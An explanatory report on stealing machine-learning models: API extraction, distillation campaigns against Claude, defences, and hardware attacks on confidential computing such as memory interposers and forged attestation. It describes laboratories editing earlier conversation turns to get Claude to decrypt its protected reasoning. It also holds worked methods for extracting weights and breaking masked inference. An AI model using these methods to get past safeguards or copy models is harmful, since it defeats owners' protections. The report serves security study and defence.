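The hospital now has the whole model and never has to pay for another answer. A logistic model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided no query repeats information from the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed this out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and tested it on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one logistic model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. At Google's minimum price for such queries at the time, 50 cents per thousand, 1,485 queries would have cost about 74 cents.

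Decision trees, which sort each case through a series of simple tests, have no equation to solve. But different paths through the tests often end in different confidence values, so an attacker can change one input at a time and see when the case takes a different path. Tramèr and colleagues copied two trees on the BigML service this way, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

The real tumour detector is much harder to copy because of its size. It has thirty million weights in many layers, and the ReLU steps between layers make the equations nonlinear. The attacker must also know the architecture to use equation-solving, according to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022). When Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a 100,000-weight network in 2020, they used about 30 queries per weight. At that rate, copying the tumour detector would take 900 million queries, or more than 80,000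 years for a hospital that submits 200 scans a week.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

Large language models are far bigger, but one part of them is easier to recover. To choose the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector *h* of a few thousand numbers. The final layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to give a score for each token in the vocabulary, which has perhaps 100,000 tokens. The scores can't all vary independently, because there are far more of them than there are numbers in *h*.

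A toy model might have a hidden vector of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. The first word's score is the first number, the second word's score is the second number, and the third word's score is their sum. A customer who collects the score lists (3, 5, 8), (2, −1, 1) and (4, 4, 8) can see that the third score in each list is the sum of the first two, so the hidden vector must hold two numbers. With a real model, the customer collects several thousand lists and calculates how many are independent of one another. That count stops rising when it reaches the length of the hidden vector, which is called the model's width.

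The same lists of scores determine the final layer, except for one ambiguity. For any invertible matrix *A*,

*Wh* = (*WA*)(*A*<sup>−1</sup>*h*)

so doubling every weight in the layer and halving every hidden number, for example, would leave all the scores unchanged. No collection of answers can tell the two versions apart.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) describes extracting the final-layer weights of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The attack also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The service returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could raise each one in turn until its probability was returned. OpenAI and Google later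 changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The other layers stayed secret, and one layer alone can't generate text. The tumour detector doesn't have this weakness because it returns a single number per scan.

### Training an imitation

Distillation asks much less of the attacker. Given the answers to inputs *x*<sub>i</sub>, the customer adjusts the weights φ of its own model, *g*, to match them:

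minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>))

This is ordinary training with the company's answers in place of confirmed diagnoses, so the customer doesn't need to know the original's architecture or have any labelled scans. Probabilities are more useful for this training than plain verdicts because they show which cases are borderline. Scans scored 0.51 and 0.99 would both get the verdict "tumour", but only the first is a close call. *ADS-C* (2026), which concerns models that sort inputs into categories, calls training on such probabilities the strongest and most common form of this attack.

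A hospital that scans 200 patients a week would have 10,400 answers after a year of normal use. That is more than the 10,000 scans the company used to train the original model.

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks that copy a language model from its answers. Each attack sent 1,000 queries to a model with 70 billion weights and used the results to train a model with 8 billion. The simplest attack, which trains directly on the answers, produced a copy with an average accuracy of 61.1 per cent on six tests. Two attacks with more elaborate training methods did worse, at 57.4 and 55.8 per cent. Another, which kept only the parsed answers and discarded the surrounding text, produced a copy that was almost as accurate as the simplest attack's, but its wording was much less like the original model's.

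Raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 didn't reliably improve accuracy in four attacks that Liu and colleagues tested with different numbers of queries. But the smaller model was already a capable assistant before the attack, so much of its accuracy presumably didn't come from the attack. The experiment is therefore more useful for comparing the attacks than for measuring how much any of them can steal.

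### Distillation on an industrial scale

The largest known attempts are far bigger than any experiment. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by one of the three, MiniMax, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

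Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes much larger campaigns. The table combines figures from both reports.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
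| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Some laboratories obtained a model's answers to other people's questions. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, and that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept some of the exchanges for training.

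These accusations come from Anthropic, a competitor that also advocates limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence from account data, and in some cases other companies corroborated the findings. But it can count the exchanges much more easily than it can show how much they improved anyone's model.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that two of the February campaigns, mostly MiniMax's, could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used a set of 20 billion tokens for the corresponding stage of training. That many tokens would be enough to matter, but Interconnects cautions that another model's outputs are hard to use well and sometimes make the new model worse.

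### What an imitation lacks

A stolen weights file gives the same answers as the original on every input, including rare tumours that the thief never asked about. A copy trained on the model's answers is reliable only on cases similar to those in its training. The winning model in the breast-density contest lost more than a third of its score at an unfamiliar hospital, and a copy trained on one hospital's scans could well lose accuracy elsewhere too. Training a copy also takes engineers and computing power, which many hospitals lack but a rival imaging firm has.

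A copy can also lack the original's safety features. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse don't transfer to models distilled from it, while dangerous abilities can transfer even when few of the training exchanges involve them. The medical equivalent might be a detector that refuses to score blurred scans. A copy that the hospital trained only on clear scans would probably score blurred ones too.

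An imitation can also improve after the copying has finished. In reinforcement learning, a language model tries many answers to questions with checkable solutions, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than either method alone. Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems the new model can solve at least some of the time, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more often. A hospital could similarly distill the detector and then correct the copy with its own biopsy results.

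### What a training partner can learn

Unlike a customer, a hospital that helps train the detector through federated learning receives the model's weights every round, so it doesn't need to extract them (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*).

Split learning is a compromise in which the company gives each hospital only the model's early layers. The hospital runs a scan through them and sends their output to the company, which runs the remaining layers. During training, the company sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so that the hospital can adjust its layers. This keeps the scans at the hospital and most of the model at the company.

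The gradients give away more than the answers alone. Suppose the company keeps only a final logistic layer with the same weights as before, 2 and 4, and the intercept −3. For intermediate numbers *h*, weights *w* and a diagnosis *y* that is 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise, the gradient under the usual loss for such a model is

∂ℓ/∂*h* = (*p* − *y*) *w*

The hospital sends *h* = (0, 1) for a scan that shows a tumour. The company returns *p* = 0.7311 and the gradient (−0.538, −1.076). The hospital subtracts 1, the label for a tumour, from 0.7311 to get −0.2689, then divides both parts of the gradient by this to get the weights, 2 and 4. The log-odds of 0.7311 are 1, and the weights contribute 2 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so the intercept is −3.

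The training partner has recovered in one step what took an outside customer three queries. If the final layer had 512 intermediate numbers as inputs, the customer would need 513 answers, even if it could choose those numbers freely. The partner would still need only one step. A sensible company would keep many layers to itself, so the gradient would describe how the output responds near one scan rather than directly reveal the weights. But each training scan would still return 512 numbers instead of one, which makes an imitation easier to train.

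### Giving less detailed answers

The simplest defence is to round the answers, but this does little to protect a simple model from being copied. If the company rounded the three probabilities in the first example to 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73, the hospital would calculate an intercept of −2.94 and weights of 1.95 and 3.94, which are nearly right.

If the company returned only "tumour" or "no tumour", the hospital could look for the points where the answer changes. With a brightness of 0, the answer changes at a diameter of 1.5, and with a diameter of 0, it changes at a brightness of 0.75. By halving the range with each query, the hospital can find each point to within a thousandth of the original range in ten queries. The two points give it the line between the two answers, so it can reproduce all of the model's answers after twenty queries instead of three. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks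 using only such labels still produced copies that matched the original on more than 99 per cent of the input space for several kinds of model, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Honest radiologists would pay for this protection, because they could no longer read the scans scored 0.99 before those scored 0.51.

Developers of language models hide the model's reasoning and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues got around this restriction by asking a weak model to expand each summary and final answer into a full chain of reasoning. After reinforcement learning, a model trained on these reconstructions did about as well as one trained on the original reasoning. They used the same approach on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The attackers' models were small, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. Leaving more out of the final answers would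 make reconstruction harder, but it would also remove steps that honest customers need, for example when a mathematician asks for a proof.

### Limiting and inspecting queries

A limit on queries protects well against exact extraction, which takes far more queries than any hospital has patients, but poorly against imitation. Under a limit of 300 scans a week, a hospital with 200 patients could still build a training set for an imitation within a year. The same limit would stop an honest research team from running the detector on 50,000 archived scans.

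Attackers can also open more accounts. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is normal for a busy programmer. The tumour company can guard against this more easily because it knows which hospitals it has contracts with, whereas Anthropic has to ask suspicious customers to prove who they are.

Detection programs look for customers whose queries differ from normal ones. Two of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested recognised an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups, but they largely failed to distinguish ordinary traffic from an attack that drew its questions from existing collections. A hospital that copied a model by submitting its own patients' scans would be even harder to catch, because its queries would be normal.

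Large developers can search for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Anthropic found several of the campaigns this way, but when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Honest customers also have to accept that the developer inspects what they send, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to store any of it.

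### Altering the answers

The company could instead alter its answers so that any model trained on them performs worse. Antidistillation sampling does this to a language model's text. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which reduced the protected model's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. The student models, which were trained on the altered text, did worse straight after distillation. But reinforcement learning brought the students from the two milder settings almost level with a student trained on unaltered text. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which left the protected model itself nearly useless.

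Liu and colleagues found that the same method hindered one attack and had little effect on two others. Rewriting the model's reasoning before releasing it hindered the attacks more consistently, but only modestly.

Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent loss would usually be too much for a developer to accept, and in medicine it certainly would be. A detector that found 90 of 100 tumours would find only 81 after a loss of that size. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, also consider this balance particularly difficult when mistakes have serious consequences. The company could alter only the probabilities and not the verdicts, but doctors use the probabilities too.

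### Whether the newest defences hold

Anthropic and the distillers have adapted to each other. Anthropic encrypts Claude's detailed reasoning before sending it to developers, who send it back with the next message so that the conversation can continue. Some laboratories found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. One laboratory tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger attack.

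Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response: the service now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it, and returns an error if anyone has changed it. The rule began with new accounts and applies to all accounts on the company's strongest models. It also affects honest developers, whose programs may stop working until they are rewritten if they shorten old messages or change the available tools partway through a conversation. In the meantime, developers can discard the reasoning, but the model may then have to produce many more tokens.

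The measures appear to have had a large effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers are extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

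That would make copying a frontier model much slower, although Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it detects. Rivals' gains may not fall by the full 90 to 99 per cent. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, and summaries may be enough for attackers who add reinforcement learning.

### Monitoring a machine that nobody can reach

These defences are hardest to use on a server with no outside connection, such as one running the detector inside a hospital. In their survey of computing environments, Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring among the defences for cloud services, but list hardware protection instead for models on local devices.

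Even on an isolated server, the company could have the program count scans and stop at 300 a week, and attestation would show that the hospital was running that version. But the count has to survive a restart. If the program stored it on the hospital's disk, an administrator could save the file on Monday and restore it on Friday, which would bring back the lower count. Encrypting the file wouldn't help, because Monday's copy would be genuine. The company would need a hardware counter that can only go up and a clock that the hospital can't change. Without a working limit, a server that handles one scan a second could label 10,000 scans in under three hours.

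Detecting an attack is harder than counting queries, because the program has only one customer's traffic to examine and can't receive updated detection rules until someone brings them. The company could require the hospital to hand over a sealed log when it renews its licence, or collect one whenever it replaces the server, but the copying might have finished months earlier. A defence ministry that disconnected its machines from outside networks to keep its queries secret is unlikely to hand over a log of them. It might agree to release the total number, but at a hospital, for example, 10,000 queries could be scans of 10,000 patients who needed a diagnosis or 10,000 scans that somebody chose for training a copy.

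## Whether hardware can keep a secret from the person who holds it

The company can rely on a locked server at the hospital only if the server's processor can withstand attacks by the hospital itself. Chip makers developed confidential computing mostly for a different situation. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) gives the example of cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud's administrator. The attacker there is software on the host, such as a hypervisor that an intruder has taken over. The machine is in a guarded building, and a cloud provider caught tapping its own servers would lose its other customers.

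The tumour company has to protect its model from someone who owns the server and can open its case. Suppliers and researchers disagree about whether the same chips can do this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the company's chips as preserving the confidentiality and integrity of AI models. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that the chips' makers rely on the operator to keep the machine physically secure, even though many applications use the chips to avoid trusting the operator.

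### What the chip makers promise

AMD assumes that the host's start-up firmware, hypervisor, drivers and other virtual machines are all malicious and may work together. It also claims some protection against physical attacks, such as removing the memory chips and analysing them elsewhere. But it excludes attacks on the memory bus (the wiring between the processor and the memory) while a virtual machine is running. AMD considered these attacks very complex and demanding of significant resources.

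Intel (2025) similarly says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against one who alters memory or restores old contents.

NVIDIA's stated aims are more ambitious. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its scope but includes basic ones. One goal is to stop an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to observe or change the traffic, from extracting data or code from the memory bus or the link to the GPU. But the paper leaves the CPU maker to protect main memory, so NVIDIA's goal for the memory bus depends on Intel and AMD, which both exclude that attack.

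### Reading memory without the key

A memory interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All the data passing through it is encrypted, but current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same value stored at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program stores 0, then 1, then 0 again at one address, and the interposer records the ciphertexts K7, P2 and K7. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the first and third values are equal. If the observer can work out from the program's code that the first value was 0, K7 means 0 at that address from then on. With enough such matches, the observer can build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to values for that part of memory.

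This is enough to find a signing key. To sign a message, represented by the number *z*, a common method called ECDSA combines the secret key *d* with a random number *k* that it uses only once. The signature consists of a number *r*, which depends on *k*, and

*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*

In practice the numbers are enormous and the division is modulo a prime, but small numbers show the weakness. If *z* is 20, *r* is 3, *d* is 14 and *k* is 31, then *s* is 62 / 31 = 2. Anyone can see *z*, *r* and *s*. Someone who also learns *k* can multiply 2 by 31 to get 62, subtract 20, and divide by 3 to get the secret key, 14.

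The signing program handles *k* a few bits at a time, using each group to look up an entry in a table in memory. Chuang and colleagues made a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries and compared it with what the program fetched. If each lookup uses four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit *k*. They obtained one of Intel's attestation keys, which sign attestation reports, after observing only one signature.

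The processor also doesn't check whether memory holds the latest data written to it. If an interposer saves an encrypted value and later puts it back at the same address, the value decrypts correctly but is out of date. A hospital could in principle use this to reset the program's count of scans in memory, as it could by restoring an old file from disk, unless the program checked a hardware counter before every scan.

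NVIDIA's encryption of the link to the GPU mixes a new number into each message, so the same data looks different every time. Both ends also count the messages, so a replayed one fails. Doing something similar for all of main memory adds much more overhead. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but Chuang and colleagues give its limit as 512 megabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for the server version. The tumour detector and one scan come to 277 megabytes, so they might have fit in the older design. Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026).

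### The attacks of 2025

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an observer could learn which memory addresses a protected program used. AMD had some reason to consider bus attacks expensive that year. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of a memory-tapping set-up at about $170,000. Three attacks published in 2025 cost far less.

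| Attack | Type of memory | Protection broken | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD protected virtual machine |

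Battering RAM is the only one of the three that interferes with memory instead of just observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected memory through an address of their own. BadRAM, an earlier attack by members of the same team, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM evades these checks because its interposer behaves normally during start-up and redirects the addresses afterwards. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says that a data centre maintenance worker could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

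WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* notes that the WireTap device can be built from readily available second-hand electronics. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail equipment with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with old logic analysers. The Intel machines they compromised had every security update and passed attestation as fully trusted.

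Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the TEE.fail attacker has to take over the operating system's kernel as well as get physical access to the server. An intruder in a cloud provider's data centre would find it difficult to take over the kernel. A hospital's administrator already controls the kernel and has a key to the server room, so the two requirements that protect cloud customers don't protect the tumour company.

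### Why a stolen attestation key is so damaging

The researchers mostly targeted keys rather than weights, but an attestation key is enough to get the weights. A hospital that has extracted this key can forge the report that the company's key broker requires and include its own public key in it. It can then read the broker's reply and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. Because the approved program never runs, it can't enforce a lease or a limit on scans.

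If the hospital had extracted only the key to the tumour model, only that model would have been exposed. With the attestation key, it can also request next year's version and models from any other supplier whose broker accepts the same chip. It could also sign reports for other people. Chuang and colleagues could forge reports for both SGX and TDX with one Intel key, without using any protected hardware.

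Requiring evidence from the GPU as well didn't stop them. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running two applications without any protection. One of the applications was a front end for a language model.

Guarding the attestation key better would not protect the other secrets in memory. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all keep the same master key inside SGX. They extracted a different key directly from the protected program on one computer and used it to obtain the master key. A company that sells a model to 300 hospitals is exposed in much the same way, because any one hospital could extract the weights that all 300 use.

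### Breaking in without opening the case

In 2026 researchers found ways to forge AMD's reports using software alone. AMD derives each signing key from a secret seed built into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the seed and passes only the result to the firmware, using fewer rounds of hashing for newer versions. Suppose version 9 receives the seed after one round and version 8 after two. Someone who breaks into version 8 can't undo the second round, so they can't sign a report that claims to come from version 9.

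Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got around this by recovering the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. In 2021, AMD had disclosed a flaw in the start-up code built permanently into the chip. Shen and Qin exploited it to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The chip stores the seed in fuses, tiny switches that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Their code couldn't read these fuses, but AMD had failed to stop it from setting them to 1. Setting a fuse alters the signing key only if the fuse was 0, so the researchers could work out the seed one bit at a time.

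With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, so a report that lists the latest version proves nothing about that machine. The attack requires control of the host's software and firmware, which attackers have under AMD's threat model. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan chips, and a cautious model owner could refuse to send its model to them.

Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, another attack within AMD's threat model. The host's start-up firmware is supposed to lock the settings that control how requests reach memory. A hospital that owns its server can install malicious firmware that skips this step and, using a second flaw, reads a protected virtual machine's memory and forges its attestation reports.

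### What the host can learn by watching

The host can also gain information without reading protected memory. It still decides where the virtual machine's memory pages are stored, and it can temporarily block a page and see when the program tries to access it.

Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, used this to recover conversations from a language model running under Intel TDX. Their attack applies to programs that save time by skipping neurons (small units of the network) that are inactive for the current word. A program that skips a neuron doesn't fetch that neuron's weights, so the pages it requests reveal which neurons were active. The attacker then tries likely words on a separate copy of the model until one produces the same pattern. Watching 100 neurons was enough to reconstruct prompts and answers almost word for word, and the monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7 to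 7.2 per cent.

The attack exposed what customers typed but not the weights, which the attacker had to have already to test the words. A hospital gains little by spying on its own scans, but the leak would matter if the hospitals used a neutral research centre as the host. The tumour company can avoid this particular leak by having its program fetch every weight for every scan.

A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists another side-channel attack, HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights in 2024 by observing changes in ciphertext. AMD has since added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but Chuang and colleagues showed that a device on the memory bus can bypass it.

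AMD leaves it to programmers to guard against many other side channels. In *TDXRay*, its reply to a study of how a host can trace memory use under Intel TDX, AMD calls such techniques known and out of scope. It recommends constant-time programming, which makes a program's running time independent of its secrets. The tumour company's engineers would therefore have to find and remove these leaks themselves.

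*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls access to the GPU's memory but does not encrypt it, because the GPU reads the weights from it so often that decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who probed the hardware or bypassed the firmware could therefore copy the weights unencrypted.

That is a serious weakness in principle, but Jain and colleagues do not demonstrate such a theft from a GPU in confidential mode. They cite the Hermes attack, which rebuilt a neural network exactly from its traffic to a GPU, but confidential mode encrypts that traffic. Large NVIDIA GPUs also have their memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for a cheap interposer. For now, a hospital would probably find the server's main memory easier to attack, even though it is encrypted.

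CloakLM scatters and shuffles the weights in the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they assume the host's operating system is trustworthy. The program might slow down an attempt by another customer of the same cloud to steal the weights, but it offers little protection against whoever administers a hospital's computers, because that person can alter the operating system.

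Model owners can't easily check NVIDIA's protection for themselves. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 MLSys conference paper on the system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The paper found that the system protects most of the data but leaves some information about the messages between processor and GPU unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge another gap in the older Hopper generation, where traffic between GPUs is unencrypted in servers with eight GPUs working together.

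### Whether the vendors' answers hold

Chip makers usually treat physical attacks as out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no measures against TEE.fail, and Intel repeated its own exclusion on the same day. A cloud customer who trusts the provider's guards can reasonably accept this, but the chip makers are not promising the protection the tumour company needs.

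AMD has sometimes done more than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates from December 2025 against a different attack that needed physical access. But an update can't replace the memory encryption built into a processor, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the problem with an update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

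Intel recommends a stronger memory mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, that checks whether anyone has altered the data. This can help against Battering RAM, which redirects memory. Intel doesn't claim that the mode stops a device that only reads memory, as in WireTap and TEE.fail, and an owner may be able to steal weights without altering anything.

Revoking keys is more useful against a trade in forged reports. If Intel learns that a chip's key has leaked, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and the tumour company's broker will refuse the chip's reports. But this depends on somebody discovering the leak, and a hospital that extracts the weights and quietly runs them on another server gives Intel no reason to act. Even if Intel revokes the certificate later, the hospital still has its copy.

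The most promising answer is to prove where the machine is. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets an organisation sign the unique identifier of every processor it owns. When the broker receives an attestation report, it also checks that the chip's identifier appears on a certificate from that organisation. This stops a thief from passing off a server in a garage as one in a well-guarded data centre. It works even if the thief has extracted the server's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the server's chip. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

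Several other schemes have a similar purpose. Intel's works only with Intel chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, but adding a machine can involve a physical inspection by members and then a majority vote.

All of these schemes trust the organisation that keeps the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach that organisation's servers. If the first hospital signs its own processors, its certificates prove to the tumour company that the model is running on a machine held by the party the company is worried about. The certificates still stop outsiders from impersonating the hospital, but they don't stop the hospital from stealing or tampering with the model. They would be much more useful if the server were at a neutral research centre or in a commercial data centre that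 the hospital's staff couldn't enter.

So none of these answers stops a determined owner, but the hardware still makes copying much harder than a contract alone does. Instead of saving a file, the hospital's staff would have to either obtain special equipment, alter the kernel and open the server, or use a software attack on a vulnerable chip. The "over-enthusiastic employee" whom Mistral blamed for its leak would probably not have gone so far, and a hospital that did would struggle to convince a court that it was an accident. But a rival imaging firm that bought a licence in order to copy the model might consider the model well worth $1,000 of equipment.

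### Machines too weak to protect the whole model

Many machines, including some recent AI hardware, have an unprotected GPU and a trusted execution environment that is too small or too slow for a whole language model. According to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the DGX Spark desktop computer doesn't support confidential computing. The tumour detector is small enough to run entirely inside a protected processor on a server, but the company might also want to sell a larger model for desktop machines, or an app for doctors' phones.

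One solution is partial shielding, which keeps the sensitive parts of the model in the protected area and runs most of the arithmetic on the GPU. The earliest designs divided the layers between the two. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls this inadequate because anyone can copy the layers left outside, and the GPU sits idle while the protected layers run.

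Newer designs disguise the numbers they send to the GPU. Suppose the GPU has to multiply the hidden number 3 by the weight 7. The protected area adds a random mask, say 50, and sends 53. The GPU returns 7 × 53 = 371, and the protected area subtracts 7 × 50 = 350 to get 21. The machine's owner sees 53 and 371 but not 3 or 21.

The GPU still needs the 7, so each design also has to disguise the weights. SLIP splits the weights into two parts, keeps the more revealing part in the protected area and gives the GPU the rest. The masks help protect the hidden weights, because an owner who saw a layer's true inputs and outputs could solve for them, as the hospital did with three made-up lumps. SecureInfer keeps the non-linear steps and several sensitive layers inside SGX and sends the GPU masked multiplications. TransLinkGuard gives the GPU all the weights in shuffled order and keeps that order secret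 in the protected area.

All these designs have to calculate the effect of the mask, which is 350 in the example. Calculating 7 × 50 takes as much work as calculating 7 × 3, so doing it in the protected area would defeat the purpose of using the GPU. Some designers therefore prepare a few masks and their effects in advance, and create each new mask by adding these together in random proportions. Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut can reveal the whole secret.

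A version of TransLinkGuard with only two hidden numbers shows why. The protected area receives (3, 8), adds the mask (10, 20) to get (13, 28), swaps the two numbers and sends (28, 13) to the GPU. For the next input, (6, 1), it uses the mask (20, 40) and sends (41, 26). The owner can see the inputs and outputs, and wants to know whether the protected area swapped the numbers. The owner tests both possibilities by subtracting each input from its output, first as sent and then with the swap undone.

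| Owner's guess | Mask implied by the first input | Mask implied by the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Not swapped | (25, 5) | (35, 25) |
| Swapped | (10, 20) | (20, 40) |

Every mask here is a multiple of one prepared mask. This rules out the first row, whose masks aren't multiples of each other, but fits the second, where the second mask is exactly twice the first. The owner concludes that the protected area swapped the numbers, and can put the weights back in their proper order. If the protected area had chosen both masks completely at random, either row would be possible.

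A real layer has thousands of numbers, too many to try every possible order. But if each mask combines, say, ten prepared ones, the masks follow a pattern that becomes visible after enough inputs. Saini and colleagues use algebra to work out the order from that pattern. They recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also works on models with 405 billion weights. It needs no flaw in the hardware, because the researchers assumed that the protected area was perfectly secure.

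They broke a related safeguard in two other systems, Soter and TSQP. These systems mix test questions with known answers into the GPU's work to check that it calculates correctly. Soter makes all its tests from ten prepared ones, so the machine's owner can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and alter the other results.

Using a fresh mask for every calculation would stop these attacks, but it requires a great deal of storage. TransLinkGuard masks the input to one large multiplication in each layer. In LLaMA-3 8B, that multiplication takes in 14,336 numbers and puts out 4,096. Storing a mask and its effect on the output for all 32 layers takes about 590,000 numbers per token, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. A 1,000-token answer would use up 2.4 gigabytes of this prepared data, and somebody would have to prepare more in a secure place before the next answer.

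SLIP also calculates the effects of its masks in advance. Saini and colleagues include it in their comparison of designs but attack only TransLinkGuard, Soter and TSQP. SLIP describes its masks as one-time pads, and they are safe from this kind of attack only if the device never reuses one. A company considering SLIP or SecureInfer should ask how the system produces its masks and what happens when the supply runs out.

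TZ-LLM avoids masks by protecting the whole model on a phone with TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates a small secure system from the phone's ordinary one. A phone has too little memory to keep a large model in the secure system permanently, so TZ-LLM stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them shortly before it needs them. This is efficient because a language model goes through its layers in the same order for every token. The secure and ordinary systems take turns using the phone's AI accelerator, so the weights never have to leave the secure system in readable form.

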